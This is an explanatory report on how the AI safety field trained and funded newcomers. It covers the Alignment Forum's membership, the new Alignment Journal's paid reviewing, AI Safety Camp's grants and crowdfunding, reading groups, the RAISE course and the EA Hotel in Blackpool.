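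### Who gets in, and who reads it

Some LessWrong users disliked the new arrangement from the first day. Forum members' posts and scores carried a special mark, and one commenter on the beta hated the extra layer of status, writing, "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us."

A more serious complaint came from an academic who had co-written a review of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the academic found it very weird that researchers had to use LessWrong as a stepping stone. Most newcomers would take LessWrong for a site about rationality, and the academic did not want a general academic audience to find the review only there. The academic thought it would be better to make the Alignment Forum the main venue and protect its quality with strict entry requirements, such as a trial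 period.

The team replied that it had been open about being very unlikely to accept almost any application. It thought of members more as curators than as authors, since anyone's work could reach the forum if a member promoted it. It also argued that the closed comment section was nearly the whole attraction for member researchers. This is a reasonable defence of a small membership, but it doesn't tell an outsider how to join. When a newly approved member asked why they had been accepted, an administrator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that a batch review of old applications before an event had approved three or four people. The usual ways in were to write LessWrong comments that members promoted, to have a name the administrator recognised from good alignment work, or to attend the right event. The last two favour people who already know the field's insiders.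 A later version of the forum's FAQ still put the membership at 50 to 100, although it listed a newer research organisation among the members' employers.

The forum's success also makes some alignment research harder for academics to find and cite. Habryka estimates that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Even Christiano, who has his own blog, published the influential essay *What Failure Looks Like* only on the Alignment Forum. To Habryka, this shows that an attentive audience leads people to write things they otherwise wouldn't. But if his estimate is right, a computer scientist who reads only journals and conference proceedings misses most of this work, and one who does find it has no formal publication to cite. Some members planned to publish formally later. One, who reported faults in the beta's equation editor, wanted to copy large chunks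 of forum essays into papers.

### A journal after all

In 2026 the physicist Jess Riedel and the researcher Dan MacKinlay announced the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal. They agreed with the Alignment Forum's founders that existing journals are too slow and that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term gains in performance. They wrote in the journal's first announcement that forums avoid these problems, but "generally at the expense of quality certification and institutional ...". Hype and fashion can also draw readers' attention to the wrong work.

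Their detailed plan describes forum feedback as extremely uneven. A few popular pieces get deep scrutiny, while most others often get no expert review. Universities give researchers no credit for informal reviewing, so experts have little reason to spend a week on someone else's proof. People outside the field, including funders, find it hard to tell which results an expert has checked. Open comment threads can drift off topic, and the journal's founders expect people to be more honest and less defensive in confidential discussions than in public ones.

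They plan to address the shortage of reviewers by paying them, probably $500 to $2,000 each per paper. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, with that sum doubled for excellent work. They would get another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary would earn $1,500. The summary, or "reviewer abstract", describes what a paper contributes, its weaknesses and who should read it, whereas most journals reveal only that they accepted the paper.

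Riedel and MacKinlay think an average of about $3,000 to review a paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, all the known grants and gifts to LessWrong 2.0 by 2018 would have paid for reviews of about 63 papers. The forum got its reviews free from people whose employers were already paying them.

The journal is also funded by philanthropy. According to the Alignment Journal, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, paid for the first year, SFF added some support, and the company NTT Research helped in kind. The journal's fiscal sponsor is Principles of Intelligence, a charity that runs a research fellowship. One of the founders hoped the journal would later have a broad and diverse set of funders.

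The founders had expected the first submissions in April at the earliest. On 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced that anyone could submit. Around then, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, which together had three of the nine reviewers they needed. It is too early to tell whether paying reviewers will fill the other six places.

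If the journal succeeds, it will cover only part of what the forum does. Its editors want theory, or experiments that test a theoretical claim, and will usually reject benchmarks and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also plan to advertise submissions on the Alignment Forum to find reviewers, and Christiano sits on the journal's advisory board. The journal also shares the forum's insularity. A reader of *An alignment journal coming soon* pointed out that the announcement seemed to address LessWrong's community rather than the wider scientific world. A member of the team replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording.

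### What the forum cost

The team never published a separate budget for the Alignment Forum, and there is no sign that anyone made a grant for it alone. At the launch, the team thanked BERI, EA Grants, Rogstad, Beckstead and Matt Wage, a trader known for giving away half his pay. The first three had funded LessWrong 2.0. It is not known how much Beckstead and Wage contributed, or whether Beckstead gave his own money or recommended a grant of someone else's. Their support may account for part of the gap in LessWrong's known funding for 2018 and 2019.

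Most of the extra cost must have been programmers' time. Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock built the forum, and they had the beta ready a couple of weeks after the plan was settled. The launch came sixteen weeks later. At the rate of LessWrong's known income, those sixteen weeks would have cost about $21,000. That figure overstates the cost because the team was also running LessWrong, but it also leaves out unpublished gifts. The true cost was probably in the low tens of thousands of dollars.

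That pays for a website but not the research on it. MIRI, OpenAI and CHAI employed or supported the people who wrote the three introductory series. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and OpenAI therefore helped pay for much of what newcomers read, even if the foundation gave the forum nothing directly.

### From 200 hours to 30

Habryka claims that in 2017, learning enough from public material to understand and contribute to alignment research was basically impossible, or at best took more than 200 hours. By 2020, he says, many people could do it by spending 20 to 30 hours reading the best posts on LessWrong. If so, each newcomer saved at least 170 hours, or about a month of full-time work. These are the team's own estimates, from a 2024 appeal for donations, and Habryka cites no test that timed newcomers as they learned the material.

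Shah broadly agreed, writing in 2020 that the forum had raised the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. He knew the subject well, but he had written one of the three series the forum launched with. He also wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, which made the field easier to learn independently of the forum. His rating implies a thirtyfold improvement, but 3 out of 10 is still a poor mark for a textbook. Both men were also judging reading material, and someone who has spent 30 hours on the best posts may know which problems are open without having tried to solve one.

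## AI Safety Camp: from volunteer retreat to public appeals

AI Safety Camp started because Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had spent about a year studying AI safety online, couldn't find anyone to work on it with. In November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in her position. She left with a vague plan to rent a place and invite people to try doing research together.

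The other organisers joined mostly by chance. Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard Linsefors describing her idea at an Open Philanthropy office hour. While couchsurfing, she met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they started a Facebook group. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group in time for the first call. The core team, all volunteers, formed within a week.

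### Ten days on Gran Canaria

The team planned a full camp for July 2018 and a small trial in April on Gran Canaria, because the island was cheap and the team had local help there. Greg Colbourn, who was planning a hotel in Blackpool where researchers could stay free, booked a flat for 12 people. Then 32 people applied, most of them with good applications, so the team rented an entire hostel instead and ran the full camp three months early. It accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come. According to a report that Linsefors co-wrote, the rush led to costly mistakes, such as spending too little time comparing venues, and most of the organisers were too exhausted to lead another camp soon.

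The camp had no teachers and was only for people who already wanted to work on AI safety. After an interview call, successful applicants listed the topics that interested them, and five teams formed around the most popular ones over a series of group calls. The teams prepared online for about six weeks so they wouldn't have to spend the camp reading papers.

The organisers wanted to train people without using much of the scarce experts' time, but even a few hours were hard to get. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. The organisers also couldn't tell which experts to ask until the teams had chosen their topics, and by then the answers might come too late. In the end the teams had to approach advisers themselves, and some got comments on their proposals from established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

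The camp itself lasted ten days. The teams spent most of the time on their projects and had a day and a half off. On the fifth and sixth days the organisers ran sessions for teams that were stuck, including "research ducking", in which people explain a problem aloud to a partner and often notice the flaw themselves. A few participants found these sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that the teams wanted for research. Two experienced mentors from CFAR's workshops came to help with personal problems but had very little to do.

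The organisers had set two goals for the July camp: at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising, and at least three participants with funding or a research job within a year. A month after Gran Canaria, one team was writing a paper. The organisers already counted the second goal as met, apparently because Christiano had agreed to fund a whole team's further work. At least two people had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported more motivation or confidence. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came, so what they did next can't be attributed entirely to the camp.

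The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some things the organisers bought themselves. Lotta and Claes Linsefors, presumably relatives of the founder, gave €4,000. Colbourn gave €3,430, MIRI €3,223 and CEA €2,961. The gifts exceeded the cost by €2,042, and the organisers' report mentions no fee for participants. Donors were meant to pay for beds, meals and low-income participants' travel. The next camp, in Prague that October, was also free. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which helped to run it, received the leftover money and applied to EA Grants for more.

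Private individuals therefore gave about 55% of the first camp's funding, a far larger share than small donors are known to have given LessWrong 2.0.

### Four grants from a doubtful funder

In the spring of 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $25,000 for a third camp, near Madrid. Habryka, who sat on the fund's committee while running LessWrong, said he had heard broadly good things from past participants and thought people in Europe had few other chances to work on alignment. In the fund's announcement he called the grant a good bet because the cost "seems small compared to the expected size of the impact".

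He also had concerns. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants. The organisers said everyone on Gran Canaria had got along well, so the conflicts may have been in Prague. Habryka also worried that the camp could become the main centre of alignment research in Europe and do lasting damage if it wasn't good enough. Nicole Ross of EA Grants had considered funding the camp too, but she and Habryka agreed that the LTFF would do it. He published her concerns along with his own. She worried that very talented people might meet weaker participants and form a low opinion of the field, and that someone might be sexually harassed at a residential event whose organisers didn't know how to respond.

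Five months later the fund gave $41,000 for another camp, with 25 to 30 places. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka wrote that of the grants he had recommended, "I am most uncertain about this one." His biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship. Every team in Prague had produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository, but he found no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. He became more optimistic when he heard that experienced researchers would attend a workshop to help choose the next topics.

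In April he had said he wanted to talk to the organisers before renewing the grant, but he didn't find the time. After approving the money, he discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers. He published both facts in an addendum. He also wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly.

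The fund's next grant, in November 2019, was $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. In a short explanation, Habryka (2019) wrote that he had contacted more past participants, whose replies were quite positive, and had come to think that events of this kind were "more important than I had originally thought". He didn't mention the lack of mentorship again.

COVID forced the organisers to move a camp online at short notice. Ellen's 2025 appeal for donations, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, calls this the fourth camp, though the fund had listed Toronto as the fifth. The organisers had changed the name of the programme that received the August grant to the AI Safety Research Program, so they may have stopped counting it as a camp. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports a last grant of $85,000, for a partly virtual, partly in-person camp.

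The four grants total $180,000, the same amount the EA Forum listed from EA Funds in July 2022. It also listed $130,000 from SFF and $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ellen recalls receiving $35,000 in 2021 from "SFP", probably a sister programme of SFF. That $35,000 may be part of the $130,000.

| Camp or period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
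| Gran Canaria, April 2018 | CEA, MIRI, Greg Colbourn, Lotta and Claes Linsefors | €13,614 |
| Near Madrid, April 2019 | LTFF | $25,000 |
| AI Safety Research Program (grant of August 2019) | LTFF | $41,000 |
| Toronto (grant of November 2019) | LTFF | $29,000 |
| Virtual and physical camp (grant of spring 2021) | LTFF | $85,000 |
| All editions to July 2022 | SFF | $130,000 |
| All editions to July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $290,000 |
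| | **Total in dollars** | **$600,000** |

The table leaves out the Prague camp because its only known income is money left over from the Gran Canaria camp. No private individuals are named as donors after the first camp, and by 2022 almost half the money had come from FTX.

### Research leads instead of mentors

The camp stayed online after the pandemic, and the organisers later changed how it forms teams. Reviewing team applications had taken more of their time than anything else, and they were often unsure whether an applicant had the right skills for a particular project. They handed the reviewing to "research leads".

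A research lead is someone with some research experience who proposes a project. The organisers help turn the idea into a plan and advertise accepted projects to possible team members. The lead then reads the applications, picks a team and guides its work for about three months. Most people take part alongside a job or a degree. In their call for the January to April 2024 edition, the organisers, who signed as Linda and Remmelt, told prospective leads that the project was "totally in your hands".

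This made the camp cheaper and much easier to expand, because it no longer needed a venue, flights or famous mentors. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams. The ninth alone had 130 participants on 26 projects, and the tenth drew 405 applications for 32 projects.

The format doesn't fully resolve Habryka's concern about mentorship. Linsefors has said that leading a project is easier than mentoring, and that detailed plans and the leads' active involvement make up for much of their inexperience. That seems plausible for a well-defined project, such as testing a known method on new data, but less likely when the hard part is knowing which questions are worth asking, since a lead with a year or two of experience may not know either.

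### The ninth edition, run without pay

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and charities that had taken its money risked having to return it. The camp's organisers set aside $255,000 in case they had to, which was about a year's pay for three people at the $7,000 a month each that their budgets assumed. In June 2023 they froze salaries. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

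They later described this as organising the ninth edition "without funds". They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was reserved for participants' stipends, so they could pay some participants but not themselves.

Around the turn of 2024, AI Safety Camp's organisers asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding website. They proposed two budgets for a tenth edition. The smaller, $58,000, would pay two organisers for four months and cover $2,000 of software, but it included no stipends and no support for teams once they had started. The normal budget, $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and provide $185,000 for stipends.

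A private donor who had taken part in the sixth camp gave €5,000. By then he worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that grew partly out of the camp, and he thought it was "insane" that nobody was funding the camp. Five more people offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund, but the camp would receive their money only if others pledged another $21,000. The organisers said that if the appeal failed, they would have to find other jobs and the camp would probably end.

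### How a minimum pledge works

A project on Manifund can set a minimum amount to raise by a deadline. A donor promises to pay if the pledges reach the minimum and Manifund approves the project. Otherwise the donor gets the money back. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* used the same arrangement two years later.

The camp's minimum was $28,000, or four months' pay for one organiser. This would have paid for a very basic edition, in which the organisers helped the research leads for the first two and a half months and the leads then continued on their own. Donors would get their money back if the total fell short of the minimum, so someone who gave $1,000 when only $7,000 had been raised did not risk paying for part of a camp that never took place.

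The arrangement makes it safer to give early, when a project looks least likely to succeed. One donor to the eleventh edition said he didn't understand why other funders had lost interest in the camp. He still offered $500, because he would pay only if others offered about thirty times as much.

Even with a minimum, people can hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. The last donors also have a lot of influence, because if pledges stop at $27,000, $1,000 short of the minimum, the camp gets nothing. The project chooses the minimum, and a low one is easier to reach but may pay for very little. For the eleventh edition, Ellen set the minimum at $15,000 and warned donors that this would not pay for a full camp.

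The appeal for the tenth edition reached its minimum, but only after Manifund agreed to extend the deadline by two weeks. It raised $65,500. Other private donors gave $7,500, and SFF provided $30,000 in "speculation grants", small quick grants made ahead of its main round. SFF gave nothing in the main round. One of its assessors strongly supported the camp, but SFF explained that about 100 projects were competing for its money and that less money was available since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community.

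In December 2024 the organisers were still looking for money to pay the next month's stipends. Ellen reported that the tenth edition then went ahead "as planned".

### Research or researchers?

The public appeals led to a long argument about why the usual funders had stopped funding the camp. One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that the funders had a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp.

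Habryka had considered the 2023 edition for the LTFF. He looked at the research leads and their teams directly and was excited about only a small fraction of them. He thought about funding only that fraction's projects but decided against it. He still felt pretty good about the fund's grants to the early camps, but thought the plans had become much worse since 2021.

Ellen ranks the camps quite differently. He thinks the third and fourth were the worst, because he was burned out during the third and COVID disrupted the fourth, and the organisers ran both on very little money. The LTFF paid for the third and probably the fourth. They may disagree because Habryka judged the later camps by their proposed projects, while Ellen remembered how well the earlier ones had run.

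The commenter pointed out that all but two of the papers the organisers listed were from 2021 or earlier. One of the two had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop. The commenter considered this a poor result for camps with dozens of participants, and argued that the best newcomers now went to MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs people with established researchers.

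Supporters answered that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had never been high, even in the years critics praised. Linsefors said most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn and do later. She argued that relying on MATS alone makes sense only if the most talented people are the only ones who matter and MATS never rejects any of them by mistake. The camp takes people who can't leave a job for several months or whose talent isn't obvious yet, and some of them later get into MATS. One alumnus thought the camp did less for each participant than MATS but cost about a fiftieth as much. If his rough guess about cost is right, the camp would be better value even if it did a tenth as much good per person.

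The comparison depends on how much research one more average researcher contributes. The commenter believed that a small number of people do most of the valuable work, in which case a long list of alumni with jobs proves little. The camp's supporters could point to Apollo, whose two founders and several staff had attended the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, who works there, wrote that without the camp he would probably have taken at least a year longer to find a job in AI safety, and might never have found one. Other alumni gave similar accounts. Linsefors conceded that it was hard to know how well the most successful alumni would have done without the camp. The organisers had commissioned an outside evaluation, which the commenter thought less trustworthy because the organisers were paying for it.

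Some supporters also wanted the camp to be more selective about projects. Chris Leong, who had taken part in 2020 and later led a project, thought the organisers expected too much of beginners by leaving them to decide which projects were worthwhile. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a sensible explanation of how it would reduce the risk from AI. But she accepted almost any reasonable plan that was unlikely to do harm, because she thought there was a good chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment. She expected most people to dislike most of the projects and to disagree about which ones were good.

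### One organiser's views

Some of the criticism was about Ellen himself. He believes that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) can never be made safe in the long run. He had often shared essays by Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer, that argue this. The commenter was 90% sure that the essays were crankery, and noted that Christiano had written that scientists would probably agree. The commenter asked whether someone who promoted them could tell good research from bad, which is a large part of an organiser's job.

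Ellen admitted that he should not have shared some of the pieces, because they were too unpolished to guide readers through the argument. But he defended the argument itself and called Christiano's remark somewhat hyperbolic. He pointed out that Landry had received $170,000 through SFF and had discussed the argument for six hours with the researcher Anders Sandberg. This suggests that some informed people took Landry seriously, but it doesn't show that he was right. The donor who gave €5,000 remembered that Ellen had posted such things during his own camp too, and that the camp had been excellent anyway.

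Linsefors and Ellen also divided the projects between them, each choosing those for their own part of the programme. Most were in Linsefors's part. She thought that AI could probably be made safe but that researchers needed more time. Ellen's part was for attempts to stop or slow down AI development, often called "Pause AI" work. It had four projects at the start of the ninth edition, and he hoped for 15 in the next. He later estimated that there were about five such projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and roughly five times as many of other kinds.

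Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave the eleventh edition $1,000 but was reluctant to give much more, partly because of these projects. He disliked how campaigns to stop AI polarise people, and thought he might even favour getting powerful AI sooner. Ellen answered that slowing AI down need not divide people, because it would give alignment researchers more time. Linsefors also supported the Pause AI projects, and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website to get them more attention.

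The two sides also disagreed about which careers count as a success. Ellen and Linsefors consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about jobs at its competitors, although some of the camp's alumni work at such companies. Ellen told donors that this could be a reason not to give.

When someone suggested letting donors fund only the kinds of project they liked, the organisers were reluctant. They spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone, which is hard to divide by topic, and they feared that separate fundraising would cause conflicts within the camp.

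Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had programmes supporting people making early career decisions, university courses and selective schemes for "highly talented" young people, but the organisers did not think the camp fitted any of them. They had made one short request in early 2023, for money to replace their frozen FTX grant, and the foundation had refused. Ellen had also criticised it in public for supporting AI companies, and he assumed this had not helped. He had heard that another training organisation had to choose research topics the foundation's staff liked, and he and Linsefors were unwilling to do that. Linsefors was nevertheless preparing an application when she and Ellen discussed this in public.

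### What the eleventh edition would cost

By early 2025 Linsefors wanted a break from organising because, she said, she usually got tired of running the same event after a few years. She stayed on as an adviser. Ellen and the independent alignment researcher Robert Kralisch planned the eleventh edition and told donors what each level of funding would pay for.

| Total raised | What the camp would do |
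|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without a full programme |
| $40,000 | Run a full edition with 25 projects |
| $70,000 | Hire a third organiser and run 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Also pay stipends, with 40 projects |

Ellen and Kralisch expected to have at least $21,000 left from earlier camps, which they used to pay themselves. With that money, they would have $36,000 in all at the $15,000 funding level, or $18,000 each, and $61,000 at the $40,000 level, or $30,500 each. The $70,000 level would add $30,000, about the same as each of their shares, for a third person.

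The last $230,000 was for stipends. Each research lead could get $1,500 and each team member $1,000, and the camp had to add 9% for administrative fees. Leads for 40 projects would cost $60,000. Another 150 team members would cost $150,000. Together with the fees, this comes to:

($60,000 + $150,000) × 1.09 = $228,900

That leaves $1,100. The money would therefore cover about 190 people for three months, with almost four team members to each lead.

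The true cost would probably have been lower, because the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. Ellen estimated that stipends for the tenth edition, which had 32 projects, could have cost at most $142,000: $36,000 for leads, $28,000 for team members in low-income countries and $78,000 for everyone else. At the same cost per project, 40 projects would need about $178,000, so the $230,000 included a generous margin. Leads would be paid first, followed by people in low-income countries. The tenth edition had no money for the rest.

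Stipends cover only a small part of three months' living costs, but Leong wrote that his had made him less worried about money and let him concentrate on the project. Tristan Williams, who had also led a team, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends made sense, but was sure donors should pay the organisers.

The appeal raised $45,115 from 24 donations, enough for a full edition with 25 projects but not for a third organiser. Twelve donors left comments, and their gifts totalled $8,760, including $5,500 from Bushnaq and $10 from someone who hoped for a film about the dangers of AI. The other donations averaged about $3,000. The camp's many grateful alumni could testify to its value, but most of those who commented could give only $50 or $100, if anything.

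### Later grants to camp projects

Ellen lists 11 projects that began at the camp and later received grants, which total $1.378 million. Most of the money came from funders that had also supported the camp. SFF gave about $715,000, slightly more than half, and the LTFF gave $179,000. Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund each gave $200,000 to an eighth-edition project on policy for high-risk AI. Open Philanthropy is not known to have funded the camp itself.

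Two projects received almost two-thirds of the money. The policy project got $594,000. A project from the seventh edition on whether AGI could ever be safe got $305,000, all from SFF. Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, leads this second project with Sandberg. Funding for an organiser's own research is weak evidence of how well the camp trains newcomers. Without that $305,000, the total is about $1.07 million.

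Nine of the 74 teams from the first eight editions, or about one in eight, are on the list of those that went on to receive grants. The list may be incomplete, because Bushnaq's team, which received $125,000 from the LTFF, says it had further grants. Later grantmakers thought some of the projects worth far more than the camp had spent on them. The grants don't show that the camp caused the work, since the members of a good team might have found each other and applied for money without it.

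### Tallinn's match and the 2026 appeal

The camp's next large grant came from a single wealthy donor, Jaan Tallinn, who committed up to $200,000 through SFF's 2025 round, according to *General support of AI Safety Camp*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database. Of that, $110,000 was a promise to match other people's donations. The camp could count on only the other $90,000, which was still twice what the eleventh edition had raised on Manifund.

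The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026. A group called Groundless advertised three of its own tracks for it, including one on designing tools for a period when AI is very cheap but only moderately intelligent.

Meanwhile Ellen had begun raising money for a twelfth edition, with a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a deadline of 6 March 2026. The camp told donors that SFF would match every dollar until the end of March, up to the $50,000 left of its pledge. If the match had started at the full $110,000, donors had already used about $60,000 of it.

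Matching makes a minimum pledge more attractive, because reaching $20,000 would bring the camp $40,000. To get the match, donors had to email the camp a receipt and allow SFF to contact them. With 41 days to go, nobody had pledged anything on Manifund.

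## Reading groups, an online course and a hotel for researchers

Other projects for newcomers cost far less than AI Safety Camp. By January 2017 Søren Elverlin, who also ran a Danish AI safety group, was hosting a weekly online reading group. He explained in the announcement *AI Safety reading group* that he published slides before each meeting and presented the article himself, so people could join without having read it.

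A session starts with small talk and introductions. The host then summarises a paper for 20 to 30 minutes, everyone discusses it, and the group picks the next one. The summaries also go on YouTube, according to *AISafety.com Reading Group*. *AI Safety Reading Group* lists Christiano, Shah, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among past guests. AI Safety Camp's organisers had struggled to get a few hours of experts' time, but Elverlin asked for one evening, often to discuss the guest's own work.

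The group met every two weeks for a while and later returned to meeting every Thursday. In *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, members argued over a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. The host and another member presented the chapter together. They had worked hard to understand each other's views but still disagreed about the conclusion. Running the group mainly requires the host's time.

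In 2014 MIRI started MIRIx, a programme in which volunteers in various cities held their own workshops and study days on MIRI's research problems. MIRI reimbursed small expenses such as food.

A one-day event can also be cheap. In 2018 Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco planned an AI safety "unconference", a meeting whose participants set the programme, for the last day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They wanted AI researchers with and without a background in safety to meet. They asked the LTFF for 6,000 Canadian dollars, about $4,500, and it granted the full amount on condition that they decided to hold the event. They held it, and Lummis organised others in later years.

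The Long-Term Future Fund based its decision on direct contact with some of the organisers and on the quality of the alignment organisations taking part. It had rushed the round to finish before the end-of-year giving season, and admitted in *November 2018* (2018) that it had no time to assess many promising applications properly. It had more than 50 requests from small projects and would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of them. It gave three of them $45,500 in total and left about $24,500 unspent, so small projects that month were short of assessors' time as well as money.

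### RAISE: a course from scratch

In 2017 Toon Alfrink, an undergraduate in the Netherlands, and the local LessWrong group started RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence), which was to be a complete online course with diplomas. Alfrink had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare and knew many clever people who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a good way to learn it.

The volunteers began with corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. They collected the papers they knew of, summarised them, drew mind maps of the ideas and wrote lecture scripts from these. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, presented the lectures in front of a light board, a sheet of glass that a lecturer can write on while facing the camera. Another effective altruist gave them free use of his statistics-teaching platform.

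After nine months they had 9 summaries, 12 scripts, 4 recorded talks and one prototype lesson. In *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, Alfrink then asked for $30,000 for the next year, and another $30,000 if people were generous. Each volunteer gave about four hours a week. At that rate he expected the whole course to take more than five years, but he hoped to finish it within two with paid staff.

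Alfrink told donors that "what we are doing here isn't hard", since university lecturers often put a course together in a few weeks. He later admitted he had been naive. He had been a student assistant on a course the professor planned the day before it started, but that subject already had a syllabus and clear boundaries. RAISE had to decide what the subject was, and explaining a research paper in a new way requires someone who understands it well. When a reader asked to see the study group's work, Alfrink shared it but said he had not read all of it and did not necessarily endorse every piece.

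More than 80 people volunteered, but most did not turn up consistently, according to Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem*. Alfrink gradually switched to paying people. A couple of prominent AI safety organisations occasionally gave money, enough for about one full-time worker on a low wage. RAISE never had more than two months of funding in hand. Alfrink spent nearly all his time keeping the project going while others wrote the lessons, and he could review little of their work.

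About a year in, the team moved to the EA Hotel, a house in the English seaside town of Blackpool where people could live free while they worked on such projects. RAISE grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers in different countries to 4.3 in the same house. The EA Hotel estimated that the team's output quadrupled. When RAISE's funding ran out in November 2018, the team could carry on because it had no rent or food to pay for, and three weeks later it received an experimental grant that covered all its expenses.

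The team soon had a basic version of the course. Then the organisation behind the experimental funding, a major AI safety research group that asked Alfrink not to name it, declined to continue funding the project. The LTFF turned down a grant request too. When Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would fund, they told him, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the vision but that the course wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. He received a tentative offer of a personal grant to think about what AI safety needed, but declined it for the sake of his career. RAISE stopped in June 2019, and he took a job as a software developer at a Dutch bank.

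### A hotel for £130,000

Greg Colbourn, who had helped pay for the first AI Safety Camp, made money from cryptocurrency in 2017 and used some of it to buy the 17-bedroom Blackpool hotel for £130,000. Blackpool had been a popular resort until cheap flights took its visitors abroad, and many hotel owners could not get permission to convert their buildings into ordinary housing, so the hotels stood empty and sold for very little.

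In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, Colbourn (2018) offered guests a room, vegan meals, cleaning and laundry for up to two years, and said he would pay for the first year himself. Guests had to promise to work towards doing the most good they could, but did not have to write a detailed grant application. He could do without detailed applications only if few people applied, and he expected the hotel's location in Blackpool to put most people off.

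By his estimate, low rent made the idea cheap. A landlord who wanted a 7% annual return on £130,000 would charge £9,100 a year, or about £45 a month for each of 17 guests. Adding bills, food and a little spending money, he thought a guest could live on £5,700 a year.

The hotel came close to that. In roughly its first 18 months, it spent about £110,400, which cannot include the purchase of the building. Residents stayed for 7,600 days in total, so the hotel spent about £14.50 per resident per day, or £5,300 a year. People working on AI safety and other existential risks accounted for about 45% of those days. If they cost the same as everyone else, the hotel gave them more than nine person-years of room and board for about £50,000.

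The residents' work is harder to value. Many were studying on their own, and one worked through a statistics textbook and reproduced well-known machine learning papers. Linsefors, the founder of AI Safety Camp, came after losing the motivation to do research alone in Sweden. She guessed that she would have worked at 30% of the rate at home, and she ran two workshops and an unconference in the building. In an early survey, residents reported being 2.2 times as productive on average, but they had a reason to speak well of the hotel because they were living there free of charge.

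### Enthusiasm without money

In January 2019 the EA Hotel made its first public appeal. It had about 20 residents and cost about £10,000 a month to run. The organisers wanted £130,000 to keep it open for 18 months, or £300,000 to buy the derelict hotel next door as well and house 15 more people. They said the other hotels on the street could hold a community of 300.

Two months later Milan Griffes asked on the EA Forum why the appeal had brought in so little, and a commenter replied with doubts about the residents' work, much of which was self-study. *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* gives another explanation: the people most excited about the hotel were probably those who wanted to live there, and someone who needs a free room is unlikely to be a major donor. By then the hotel faced a shortfall of about £5,000 a month from May onward and expected to start giving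 residents notice within a month.

Professional grantmakers had other objections. With Colbourn's permission, Ross, who assessed applications for EA Grants, published her reasons for not funding the hotel's general costs. She was concerned about its management, including how it chose guests and projects, about the risk of trouble between people who lived and worked together, and about how it had handled a staffing issue and some bad publicity. She would still consider helping to pay for a good community manager.

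Donations after another emergency appeal that year covered about three months of the hotel's costs. One supporter still thought the hotel was the best use of the movement's next pound, but wrote that giving more would risk their own financial independence.

The organisers hoped that successful former residents would pay for the hotel, perhaps within three to five years, but it came to depend on institutions. It became a charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), and had received more than $80,000 from SFF by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*. In 2023 SFF, by then its largest donor, turned down its request for funding, and the charity had less than four months' money left.

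Colbourn offered to match other people's gifts up to £25,000. When a reader asked what would happen to any unmatched money, he replied in CEEALAR's 2023 appeal that he would probably pay enough to keep the hotel open until May anyway. He put the chance at 90%, or 65% if he saw too little evidence that others thought the hotel was worth funding. A £100 donation was therefore likely to save Colbourn some money rather than bring in an extra £100. He said he mainly wanted evidence that he wasn't the only one who believed in the hotel.

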